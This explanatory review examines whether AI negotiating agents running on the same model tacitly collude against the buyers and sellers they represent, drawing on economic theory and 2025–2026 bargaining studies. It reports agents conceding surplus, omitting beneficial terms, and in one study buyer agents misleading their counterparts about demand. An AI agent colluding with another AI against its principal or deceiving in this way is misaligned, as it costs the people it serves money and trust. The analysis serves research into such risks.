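# Tacit collusion between AI agents from one provider that represent opposing parties

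## What collusion means when one model represents both sides

An AI agent is a running copy of a language model, or another program, that acts on somebody's instructions. In a negotiation, it reads messages, makes offers, and accepts or refuses the other side's offers. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. The company that trains and supplies the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is the provider. When a buyer and a seller each use an agent to negotiate, they may have picked the same provider without knowing it. Two copies of one model then negotiate with each other under different instructions. Experimenters often call such a same-model pair "self-play". Two agents that run on different models are a mixed pair.

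Tacit collusion is coordinated conduct without an explicit agreement. Economists usually apply the term to competing sellers who keep prices high. When copies of one model represent both sides of a deal, another worry is that they will settle on terms that reflect their common training, or their relation to each other, more than what the two principals wanted.

People have already traded this way on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long classified-ads marketplace for employees in the company's San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. In one message, an agent expressed delight that some goods were going to "a fellow Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's model). Such a remark doesn't lose anyone money, but a principal who read it might wonder how hard the agent had bargained.

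Suppose a seller will take no less than $600 for a used laptop and a buyer will pay no more than $1,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Prices from $600 to $1,000 make up the range of possible agreement. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is $400, and the price determines how it is split. At $800, each side gains $200. A party's outside option is what it can get if the talks fail, such as another offer or, for the seller, keeping the laptop. The reservation price normally follows from the outside option. A deal is efficient when no other terms would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

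### Four things that are easy to confuse

In seller collusion, competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level, so they gain and their customers lose. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion more precisely. Agents sustain payoffs above the Nash level, which is what they would earn if each did its best against the others in a single round, and a third party's welfare falls below its own Nash level. Pricing programs have done this without any instruction to collude, a result that *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey by economists, calls remarkable. The agents in such a case are entirely loyal to their principals, because each earns its principal more money than honest competition would have.

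In collusion against principals, agents on opposite sides of a deal reach terms that serve something other than what their principals asked for, and at least one principal is worse off. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion similarly, as an agent failing to adhere to its assigned role as a result of interaction with other agents. This is close to the reverse of seller collusion, in which an agent exploits customers for its employer. Seller collusion is therefore rather weak evidence of collusion against principals, since the agent has shown no willingness to betray its employer.

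Two copies may also behave alike with no strategic purpose. Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to choose round numbers and split the difference. Both copies then drift towards $800, as each would against a human or a rival provider's model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion in the usual sense as a coordinated deviation from rules or norms by several actors to gain an advantage at others' expense. A shared habit involves no coordination or pursuit of advantage, though it can cost a principal just as much money.

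Copies cooperate deliberately only if each knows or believes that its counterpart runs on the same model and chooses differently because of it. Such cooperation is one possible cause of collusion against the principals, but it can also benefit them. Two agents that trusted each other enough to reveal their reservation prices would never miss a deal that both sides wanted, whereas more guarded agents sometimes would. However, the seller could lose out if its agent revealed the $600 minimum while the buyer's agent concealed the $1,000 maximum.

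Two agents running on the same model do not always collude. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) shows a negotiation in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays both parts and the buyer does not know the seller's costs. The seller's reservation price is $1.29, but its agent offers the goods at $1.95, a 51% markup, and calls that a "fair price". This is a single example, so it does not show how often such agents bargain this way.

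*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) uses a similar term for a different problem. It simulated a shopping platform and six sellers that separately learned to exploit the biases of a shopper's agent, such as its preference for products near the top of a list. Although the platform and sellers never communicated, consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price, was 37.1% lower than in a fair market. As in collusion against principals, the shopper loses through the agent. But the agent in this simulation only follows a fixed rule of choice, and the platform and sellers gain by exploiting it. When the same model represents both sides, the suspicion is that the shopper's own agent may be taking part in the collusion.

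### Collusion inside organisations

Economists had a theory of disloyal delegates long before language models existed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers a principal, a supervisor and a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor checks a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal, who sees only that the parts arrive. If the report is honest, the principal can pay the worker by quality. But the supervisor can instead report too few faults and share what the principal overpays with the worker. In the extreme version, the reports become worthless and the principal would not hire a supervisor.

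Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, explains the version that Tirole published in 1986. There the supervisor finds proof of the worker's private information only some of the time. If proof always turned up, the principal would know that a silent supervisor was lying. Because it sometimes fails to turn up, the supervisor can plausibly claim to have found nothing. To prevent this, the principal must make honesty pay:

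payment to the supervisor > stake of collusion ÷ transaction cost of collusion

The stake is what the worker gains from silence. The transaction cost reflects how much of a secret payment the two lose in arranging it. If silence is worth $100 to the worker and half of any secret payment is lost, the stake is divided by two, so the principal has to offer more than $50 for an honest report. The inequality leaves the principal with three remedies: rewarding honesty, lowering the stake and making side deals more expensive.

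The information problem applies to AI agents almost unchanged. A seller who receives $800 cannot tell whether the agent pushed the buyer as far as the buyer would go or stopped early. The motive for collusion carries over less easily. Tirole's supervisors are rewarded for colluding, though seldom in cash, because cash leaves evidence. For example, workers spare a lenient foreman a strike, and a defence contractor later hires the civil servant who supervised it. A copy of a language model cannot keep a reward, and it may not exist an hour after the deal closes. If it favours its counterpart, the cause must be a disposition it learned in training, such as an eagerness to reach agreement, or its reasoning about how a copy of itself will act.

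Tirole's account of how people enforce such bargains also needs adjusting. Courts will not uphold a secret deal, so the parties rely mostly on meeting again, and organisations respond by rotating in supervisors who have no ties to the workers or by bringing in outside auditors. Two agents that meet once have no future meeting to rely on, but rotation would do very little against a same-model pair, because a new copy has the same training as the copy it replaces. Only a different model would correspond to Tirole's outside auditor.

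*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) treats the harder case in which the colluders can talk to each other but hold private information that neither can prove. In Laffont's summary of this work, the side deal costs nothing to enforce, and the only obstacle is that the colluders do not know each other's secrets. This obstacle gives some hope that collusion will do less damage than feared, and it also applies to copies of one model. Two copies have the same trained weights but separate contexts, and the $600 appears only in the instructions of the seller's agent. The buyer's agent cannot find it by introspection, so it has to ask and then decide whether to believe the answer.

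Both theories put a single principal above the colluders, which is their largest difference from a sale. Laffont separates "horizontal cliques" of equals, such as bidders who rig an auction, from "vertical cliques" that join different levels of a hierarchy. Seller collusion is plainly horizontal. Collusion against principals most resembles one of his vertical examples, in which the organiser of an auction works for the seller but favours certain bidders. When AI agents represent both sides of a sale, each agent is in the organiser's position, and their principals have opposing interests.

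### A definition by results

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offered a general definition in 2023 for agents that learn and act over time while each sees only part of the situation. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate it in full. Take a baseline way of playing, π, and another, π′. The second is weakly collusive relative to the first if one can name a group of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty group of victims such that

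- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim,

where U is the total reward a party can expect, with later rewards discounted. Strong collusion requires in addition that both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, so that no player could gain by changing its own conduct alone. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for the weak form, because language-model agents need not play equilibria.

This definition of collusion does not depend on intentions, which is an advantage with language models because nobody can observe their motives directly. It also means that an innocent change of habits can count as collusion if the people specified in the definition gain and lose from it.

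The definition works as it stands for seller collusion. The sellers' agents are the colluders, profit is their reward, and the customers are the victims. For collusion against principals, the problem is the word "colluder". If an agent's reward is its principal's gain, the principal of a colluding agent can never be a victim, because it does better whenever the agent does. The agent would need a separate reward, and no one knows how to measure that. The part of the definition about victims is still usable, because one can compare a principal's dollars with a baseline and leave open what, if anything, the agents gained.

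### Why two agents cannot both fail on price alone

In the laptop sale, at any price p between $600 and $1,000, the seller gains p − 600 and the buyer gains 1,000 − p, so their gains always total $400. If the copies settle at $800 when tougher bargaining would have produced $850, the seller loses $50 and the buyer gains $50, which means the buyer's agent has served its principal well. So when only the price is at issue, two agents cannot both fail their principals by choosing a price inside the range, however friendly they are with each other, and a price of $800 is not by itself evidence of collusion.

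Agreeing on a price can still betray one side. If the seller has another firm offer of $900, the seller's reservation price rises to $900 and the range of possible agreement shrinks to between $900 and $1,000. A seller's agent that accepts $800 then leaves the seller $100 worse off than walking away would have, while the buyer gains.

Both principals can lose only if the total surplus shrinks or part of it goes to someone else. Suppose the original sale, without the second offer, could include fast delivery, which is worth $150 to the buyer and costs the seller $50. Including it would add $100 to the surplus. Two agents that agree on $800 and never raise the subject of delivery forgo that $100. With delivery in the contract, any price strictly between $850 and $950 would leave both principals better off than the $800 deal does.

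| Terms | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800, seller has no other offer | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| $800, seller has another offer of $900 | −$100 | $200 | $100 |
| $950, seller has another offer of $900 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| $900 with fast delivery, no other offer | $250 | $250 | $500 |

Each gain in the table is relative to walking away.

Delay also hurts both sides, since weeks of courteous messages waste both principals' time. So does a deal that the agents should have refused. If the seller has the $900 offer and the laptop is worth only $850 to this buyer, no price suits both, and an agreeable pair that settles at $875 anyway costs each principal $25. The benefit can also go to a third party. Suppose the copies route the payment through an escrow service that neither principal asked for, at a fee of $60 split evenly. The buyer pays $830, the seller receives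 $770, and the service takes $60 of the surplus. If the provider owned that service, the case would look much like Tirole's, with a hidden beneficiary outside the formal contract.

### Compared with what?

Incompetence can also cause each of these losses. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that negotiate for consumers and merchants. In one example, the buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, and the agent committed to $900. This suggests that the agent could not keep to a budget, and nothing in the example indicates that it colluded with the seller's agent.

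Loyal agents can waste surplus too. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility that principals, free to choose their agents' preferences, will enter a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. For example, each side might instruct its agent to be stubborn, causing the talks to collapse. A perfectly efficient deal is therefore too strict a standard for judging collusion, because two stubborn but loyal agents would appear to be colluding.

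The fairer comparison is with the deal that separately chosen, loyal agents would have reached for the same two principals. "Loyal" means that each agent follows its own principal's instructions as well as it can and concedes only in exchange for something. "Separately chosen" means that neither agent's conduct depends on a tie to the other, whether through common training or recognition. In experiments, the closest practical substitute is a mixed pair of about equal skill. Their skill has to match because the effects of a skill gap could easily be mistaken for loyalty or its absence. In the Stanford summary, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they did when the agents were equally capable, and weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of profit.

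Some researchers calculate a reference point instead of observing one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, examines whether agents advance their principals' economic interests by comparing their deals with a game-theoretic equilibrium. The equilibrium specifies, among other things, when the parties should agree and how they should divide the surplus. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework for agents that are supposed to cooperate, combines a judge's ratings of collusion with regret, a measure of how far an outcome falls short of a reference outcome. A calculated benchmark is exact, but it requires a full description of the game, including what each side knows, and few real sales have one.

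With any baseline, a single deal will rarely be informative, and average price and average total surplus need to be considered separately. Suppose that over a thousand laptop sales, the loyal mixed pairs settle at $850 on average and the same-model pairs at $800. Sellers in the same-model pairs therefore lose $50 a sale to buyers, which could result from a shared habit that happens to favour buyers. Suppose also that the mixed pairs omit the delivery option in 10% of sales and the same-model pairs in 40%. The extra omissions reduce the two principals' combined surplus by $30 a sale, a loss that benefits neither of them.

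## How shared training leads copies to the same terms

The tendency that leads two copies to agree on $800 for the laptop without planning to is an example of a shared prior. Training leaves such a tendency in a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so every copy has it.

### Where the habits come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Many written negotiations end with the two sides meeting in the middle, so a model that predicts such text well has learned that this is a likely outcome. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample instructions paired with good answers, and usually go on to reward it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which tends to favour courteous and balanced answers.

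In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated which stage of training makes a model's answers so alike. They fine-tuned a small pretrained Llama model on about a thousand examples, including one odd metaphor for each of five topics, such as time as a sandwich. When they then asked for a metaphor about time, the model didn't use the sandwich, and 48% of its answers compared time to a river. If they instead planted a metaphor that the model already tended to produce, a single example brought that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The model picked up the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven repetitions. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals and amplifies preferences that pretraining has already formed.

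*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reached a similar result with a simpler test, in which 105 models gave one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." The developer of one open model had published a version from each stage of training. After pretraining, 23% of that model's answers matched the most common answer across all 105 models. This rose to 54% after the first round of fine-tuning and 57% by the end of training. But the pretrained version already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

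Neither study involved bargaining. If bargaining habits form in the same way, splitting the difference is already a likely move after pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it the standard one. A provider would then need more than a few examples of tougher bargaining to remove the habit.

Language models' readiness to agree seems better established than a preference for equal shares. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, whereas programs that calculated their best move from probabilities often refused. The evidence on fairness is more mixed. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models judged divisions of goods more strictly than people did and had a stronger preference for divisions in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. But models do not always negotiate the kind of terms they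 approve of. In the 160 trading tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), they reached agreement easily, but often on lopsided terms, and only 8.5% of Claude's results were both efficient and fair.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate without talking because some options, which he called focal points, stand out to everyone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example. Two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Random choices would match one time in a hundred, but people do much better because they tend to choose numbers such as 1, 50 and 100.

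More formally, a focal point is the Nash equilibrium with the highest salience score S(e), which measures how much equilibrium e stands out. If both players use the same S and break ties the same way, they choose the same equilibrium. If their scores differ, they may choose different ones. Two copies of one model are about as close as two players can get to sharing S.

The laptop sale has many equilibria, because once the seller's agent insists on a price between $600 and $1,000 and the buyer's agent offers it, neither gains by moving alone. The price of $800 stands out as a round number in the middle of that range, but neither agent can tell that it is the middle, since each knows only its own principal's reservation price. Both can see the offers, however, and can split the difference between them. If the seller's agent opens at $950 and the buyer's at $750, this gives $850. When both agents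 habitually split the difference, the opening offers determine the price, and the model's habits shape those offers too.

Aharon and colleagues put 28 questions from earlier experiments with people to more than 20 models. When the instruction was simply to pick an answer, with no mention of a partner, the models they examined most closely matched one another more often than people did. Their lead shrank when the instructions were to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better on the half of the questions where culture mattered more.

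Two other results suggest that the matching comes from habit. Players from the same model family matched substantially more often, because their answers were less diverse. More reasoning did not help them match. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list. On the questions that people found easier, it tended to choose whichever option was central.

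### How much of a habit reaches the price

A small model makes the effect of a shared habit easier to see. Write the price that an agent argues for as

position = m(c) + s + e

where m(c) is the model's own tendency in context c, such as the sale of a used laptop, s is the effect of the principal's instructions, and e is noise, the random variation from one run to the next. Suppose that the final price is the average of the two positions:

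price = ½(m₁ + m₂) + ½(s₁ + s₂) + ½(e₁ + e₂)

Suppose also that m differs from model to model with a variance of 9, so a typical model leans about $3 above or below the average model. In a same-model pair, m₁ and m₂ are the same number, so the full lean carries into the price and the variance from this source is 9. With two independent models, one lean often offsets the other. The variance is then (9 + 9) ÷ 4 = 4.5, and the typical deviation falls to about $2.12.

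Noise is independent between two copies, just as it is between two different models, and it averages out to almost nothing over a thousand sales. The tendency m remains because each new pair of copies repeats it. A tendency shared by every model on the market also remains, even in mixed pairs, because the variance of 9 covers only the differences between models.

The figures of 9 and 4.5 are limiting cases, because copies that represent opposite sides never have quite the same context, and m may differ somewhat between them. The calculation also assumes that m pushes both agents the same way, as a tendency toward round numbers or low prices would. Toughness instead raises the seller's position and lowers the buyer's. In a same-model pair these two effects cancel, so the price depends less on which model is used than it does in a mixed pair, where the tougher model has an advantage.

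Unlike a shared bias on price, a shared blind spot can cost both principals money. Suppose that 40% of models never propose the fast delivery, which would add $100 to the surplus, and that only one of the two agents needs to propose it for the deal to include it. A same-model pair then misses the opportunity 40% of the time, while two independent models both miss it only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The difference costs the two principals together an average of $24 a sale.

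### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples of agents making identical choices. Thirty agents running on one model came online at the same time to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

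Another example, the prisoner's dilemma, is closer to bargaining. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play it repeatedly and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similar agents therefore don't always cooperate, and two copies that both hold out for one more concession could lose a sale that a more varied pair would have closed.

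Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their context, model and scaffolding (the software around the model). It expects agents in real use to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they will not all be Claudes. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent already have different instructions, whereas the thirty game builders had the same ones. It is also unclear how much of the bunching came from sharing a model, since thirty different models might have bunched on a name too.

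Agents can also converge by reacting to one another. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents then saw everyone else's current choice and chose again, without memory, reward or any instruction to agree. Most models tended to adopt the majority's choice, and even groups of 1,000 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, could reach consensus. Two agents negotiating a sale have no majority to follow, but each reads the other's offers, and a similar pull could draw both towards the first price proposed.

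### Equal splits that miss a better deal

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies a negotiation in which the best deal is often unequal. Each agent has private projects that need particular mixtures of resources, such as three units of wood and two of stone, and both agents buy from one limited supply. Each sends up to five messages, and then both place their orders simultaneously. If the combined orders exceed the supply, neither earns anything. Three models played 720 four-round games, against copies of themselves or each other. Every model could find the best joint allocation when it worked alone with full information.

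Both agents requested the same quantity of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds (6.1% of all rounds) produced a suboptimal outcome. Yao and colleagues call this combination "perfunctory fairness", in which the agents split equally to avoid the work of finding out what each side needs.

| Model | Rounds with an equal split | Equal split and suboptimal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9% | 7.3% |
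| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The 48.8% figure alone does not show that the habit of splitting equally caused the losses. The success rates that Yao and colleagues give for each pair and each level of conflict, when averaged, imply that about 48% of all rounds fell short of the best joint outcome, including rounds in which the orders exceeded the supply. By that estimate, an equal split was no more likely to miss the best joint outcome than any other allocation.

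A further experiment is better evidence that the agents use equal splits as a substitute for missing information. When Yao and colleagues showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects at the start, perfunctory fairness fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. However, the pair repeated its previous allocation in 46.7% of correctable suboptimal rounds, up from 23.1%.

The models also differed in how often they accepted the other side's proposals. Sonnet accepted 44%, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. In a sale, a habit like Sonnet's would favour whichever agent spoke first, so two copies with identical habits can still reach a quite unequal deal.

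Pairs of different models did better than pairs of copies when the agents' goals conflicted most. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, compared with 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet. The mixed pair also over-ordered less often, in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 22.7% for the GPT-5 mini copies and 30.0% for the Sonnet copies. One plausible reason is that copies try to take the same resources. When there was less conflict, skill mattered more. At the middle level of conflict, GPT-5 mini earned 77.4% with Qwen and 85.6% with its own copy.

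### Similar models cooperate more and invent less

Models can be more or less alike, and Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured their internal similarity in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They fed the same passages to 23 open models and recorded the internal activity that each passage caused. Two models score high on representational similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, if passages that are close together in one model's internal space are also close together in the other's. They then had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, play four games that reward cooperation. The table gives the estimated rise in the outcome as similarity, measured on Wikipedia text, goes from 0 to 1.

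| Game | What the players do | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One gives a one-word hint, the other guesses the secret word | 88.2% more correct guesses |
| Public good | Each pays into a pot that grows by 30% and is shared equally | 34.8% more money |
| Divide a dollar | Each demands a share, and both get nothing if the demands exceed $1 | 29.9% more money |
| Beauty contest | Each tries to name two-thirds of the average number | 4.5% higher score |

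The pairs that Potter and colleagues observed covered only part of the scale, from 0.106 to 0.92. Across that range, correct guesses rose by about 66%.

Of the four games, divide a dollar is the most like a sale. More similar pairs of models wasted fewer dollars in it, which is good for both principals. The gap between the two models' demands did not account for this effect. Similar models may instead have understood each other better, since the players saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round. The association was strongest in the models' early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared grasp of words and meanings matters.

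In four creative tasks, however, where two models pooled their ideas before writing, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct results. For haiku, the estimate is 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten as similarity rises from 0 to 1, with no clear change in quality. These findings suggest that similar agents negotiating over the laptop would close the deal more reliably but be less likely to think of the delivery option. This is an extrapolation, because none of the eight tasks combined a price with other terms.

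### Does it matter that the provider is the same?

Models from different providers learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. If they already bargain alike, a buyer who switches to a rival provider gains little independence. In terms of the model above, let ρ be the correlation between the tendencies of two models. The variance that reaches the price is then

9 × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

which gives 4.5 for unrelated models (ρ = 0), 7.2 at ρ = 0.6 and 9 for perfect copies (ρ = 1).

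Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made a well-known case that ρ is high in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked models open-ended questions and scored the similarity of the answers with a program that turns text into coordinates. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

But much of the similarity those scores measure comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to one question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Some convergence remains after accounting for this, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

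Parikh's one-word test avoids the problem, because two answers either match or do not. Asked to name a tree, models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas 31% of people in an older survey named it first. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of model answers and 36% of human ones. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that answers from different model families were more alike than human answers in almost every language it covered. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models from 11 vendors selected sentences from documents. After adjustment for position and length, the models agreed with each other 2.3 times as much as human readers did. Agreement between two models from 2026 was about three times as high as between two from 2024, so models from different providers may be becoming more alike.

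Shared mistakes matter most when both agents miss something that costs both principals money. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Sharing a provider added only about 2 percentage points after controlling for accuracy. In a set of 349 models, it added nearly 7 points, and a shared base architecture added nearly 8. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across providers.

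These small additions apply to different models from one provider, not to two copies of one model. Models from one provider can differ a great deal. The least similar pair in Potter and colleagues' set was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In Parikh's test, Claude Fable 5 gave clearly less conventional answers than Claude Sonnet 5. When asked to name a cheese, it said gouda all eight times, while most models say cheddar. Still, models from the same family are somewhat more alike in their rarer answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, when about 43 would be expected from the models' general tendency to avoid common answers.

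So sharing a provider seems to matter rather little, and sharing the same model somewhat more. Most models probably share obvious defaults, such as a round number or an equal split. Sharing a model should matter more for less obvious choices, such as whether to mention delivery. None of these studies measures ρ for bargaining positions, where it could be higher or lower than the similarity of trees and metaphors suggests.

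Mixed pairs are a limited baseline because comparing them with same-model pairs reveals only the habits that differ between models. If every model on the market split the difference, both kinds of pair might settle at $800, and the comparison would show no effect even if loyal human negotiators would have reached $850.

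## Who gains when a model bargains with itself

A bargaining experiment can measure whether the agents reach a deal, how much surplus the deal creates, and who gets that surplus. Most studies of AI bargaining have not directly compared same-model pairs with mixed pairs, but two from 2026 did.

### A supply contract between copies

The larger of the two is *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, in which Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had agents negotiate a supply contract. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity, q, and a single payment, T. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. The profits are

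- buyer: 60 × expected sales − T
- seller: T − 30q

T cancels out when the two are added, so the surplus depends only on q. With high demand the best order is 80 units, of which the buyer can expect to sell about 76, and the surplus is about $2,160. A payment of $3,480 would split it evenly.

The agents take turns making offers, with messages in ordinary language, and both get nothing if they have not agreed after ten rounds. Each round of delay multiplies a side's profit by its discount factor, which represents its patience. The factors range from 0.4 to 0.9, and both agents know them. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first.

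Liang and Xu's benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs after every offer. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). The headline results come from the main block of 2,160 negotiations, out of 9,840 in total, in which every model negotiated with its own copy.

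| Outcome | Same-model pairs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Share of the possible surplus | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of surplus after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Copies therefore almost always agree, and on nearly the right quantity, but they are slow to do so. A round between AI agents takes only seconds, though, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure in the last row, which suggests a large loss from delay, as a stress test rather than an estimate of what a firm would lose.

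The delay seems to come from how the agents search for a deal. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and a low-demand buyer responds with a counteroffer that ends the bargaining. The sellers' agents instead opened at 60.5 units on average, roughly midway between the two levels of demand, and worked towards the right quantity from there. The strongest models took the most rounds (3.25, versus 2.75 for the weakest) and captured the most surplus before discounting (98.9%, versus 91.0%).

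The buyers' agents sometimes misled their copies on the seller's side when this served the buyer. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pose as one with low demand, because the seller will then ask for less. Agents for high-demand buyers did this at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation. Agents for low-demand buyers, who benefit from revealing their true type, tried to signal it at a rate of 64.7%.

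### The model sets the split

The buyer's share of the surplus in same-model pairs averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Qwen. The Qwen average covers three models, with buyer shares of 53%, 67% and 91%. The 91% share is for Qwen3-Max, so a seller keeps about 9% of the surplus when both agents run on that model.

On its own, that could look like a seller's agent giving in to its copy. This can be checked because Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 further negotiations between the three strongest models. The table gives the buyer's share for every combination, with same-model pairs on the diagonal.

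| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Whether a seller does better or worse against its own copy depends on the model. A GPT-5.2 seller does best against its copy, keeping 62% of the surplus, compared with 46% against Gemini and 41% against Qwen. A Qwen seller does worst against its copy, but Qwen is a weak seller against every buyer. It is also a strong buyer. Against a GPT-5.2 or Gemini seller, it gets more than a GPT-5.2 or Gemini buyer does. A strong buyer will get most of the surplus from a weak seller whether or not they share a model.

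To see how much of the diagonal this explains, we can treat the buyer's share as the sum of two numbers, one that depends on the seller's model and one that depends on the buyer's. This rule fits the six mixed pairings to within a fraction of a percentage point, and it also predicts the buyer's share when a model bargains with its copy. For GPT-5.2, the prediction is the buyer's share when it sells to Gemini (54.3%) plus the share when it buys from Qwen (66.4%), minus the share when Qwen sells to Gemini (79.0%). This leaves the sum of GPT-5.2's own two numbers, 41.7%. Swapping Gemini and Qwen in the calculation gives 40.9%.

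Based on the mixed pairs, this method predicts that the buyer's share will be about 41% between two copies of GPT-5.2, 56% for Gemini and 84% for Qwen. The actual shares are 38%, 54% and 91%. So most of the split between copies follows from how each model bargains with other models. Qwen's extra 7 points could be an effect specific to bargaining with a copy, but simple addition may also be inaccurate when one side already gets nearly everything.

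The total surplus gives even less support to the idea that copies betray their principals. All negotiations between the strongest models ended in a deal, whether the two were copies or different models. Two copies of GPT-5.2 captured 98.2% of the possible surplus, two copies of Gemini 99.8% and two copies of Qwen 98.7%. The mixed pairs captured 98.7% (GPT-5.2 and Gemini), 96.5% (Gemini and Qwen) and 95.1% (GPT-5.2 and Qwen). Most of the shortfall arose when Qwen sold to another model. Pairing GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's weaker GPT-5-mini made no clear difference to the surplus. The stronger model took the larger share whether it was buying or selling, as the stronger Claude models did in Anthropic's *Project Deal*.

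This is reasonable evidence against one form of collusion, in which both principals lose because their agents settle for a poor contract. The evidence is limited because the contract had only two terms, with nothing like the delivery option that two copies might both forget, and because no third party could profit. Sellers also got nothing if they walked away, so even the 9% that Qwen's seller received was better than no deal.

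### Patience and the power of words

Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to the discount factors in the prompt, which set how patient each side is. But patience, the strength of the model, the level of demand and the choice of who opens together explained only 15.4% of the variation across 1,998 same-model deals, with patience accounting for 13.8 points of it. The model's provider was not one of the four factors.

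Patience still has a large effect on average. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer's equilibrium share is about 13% of the surplus, but buyers' agents got 40.2%. In the opposite case, the equilibrium share is 91% and buyers' agents got 70.9%. All nine models moved the split towards the middle, which leaves the principal in the stronger position with less. This resembles the tendency to split equally that most models appear to get from training. Mixed pairs of the strongest models did the same, so this does not depend on both agents using the same model.

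A principal can tell the agent to act more or less patient than the principal is. When waiting lost little value, sellers did best on average with every model if the prompt stated their patience accurately. Five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt understated their patience, even though patience is an advantage in theory. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests that other kinds of instruction matter less. In that experiment, Claude agents swapped books on behalf of employees in six offices. When Anthropic re-ran the trading with other models and other instructions, the choice of model made more difference than the instructions.

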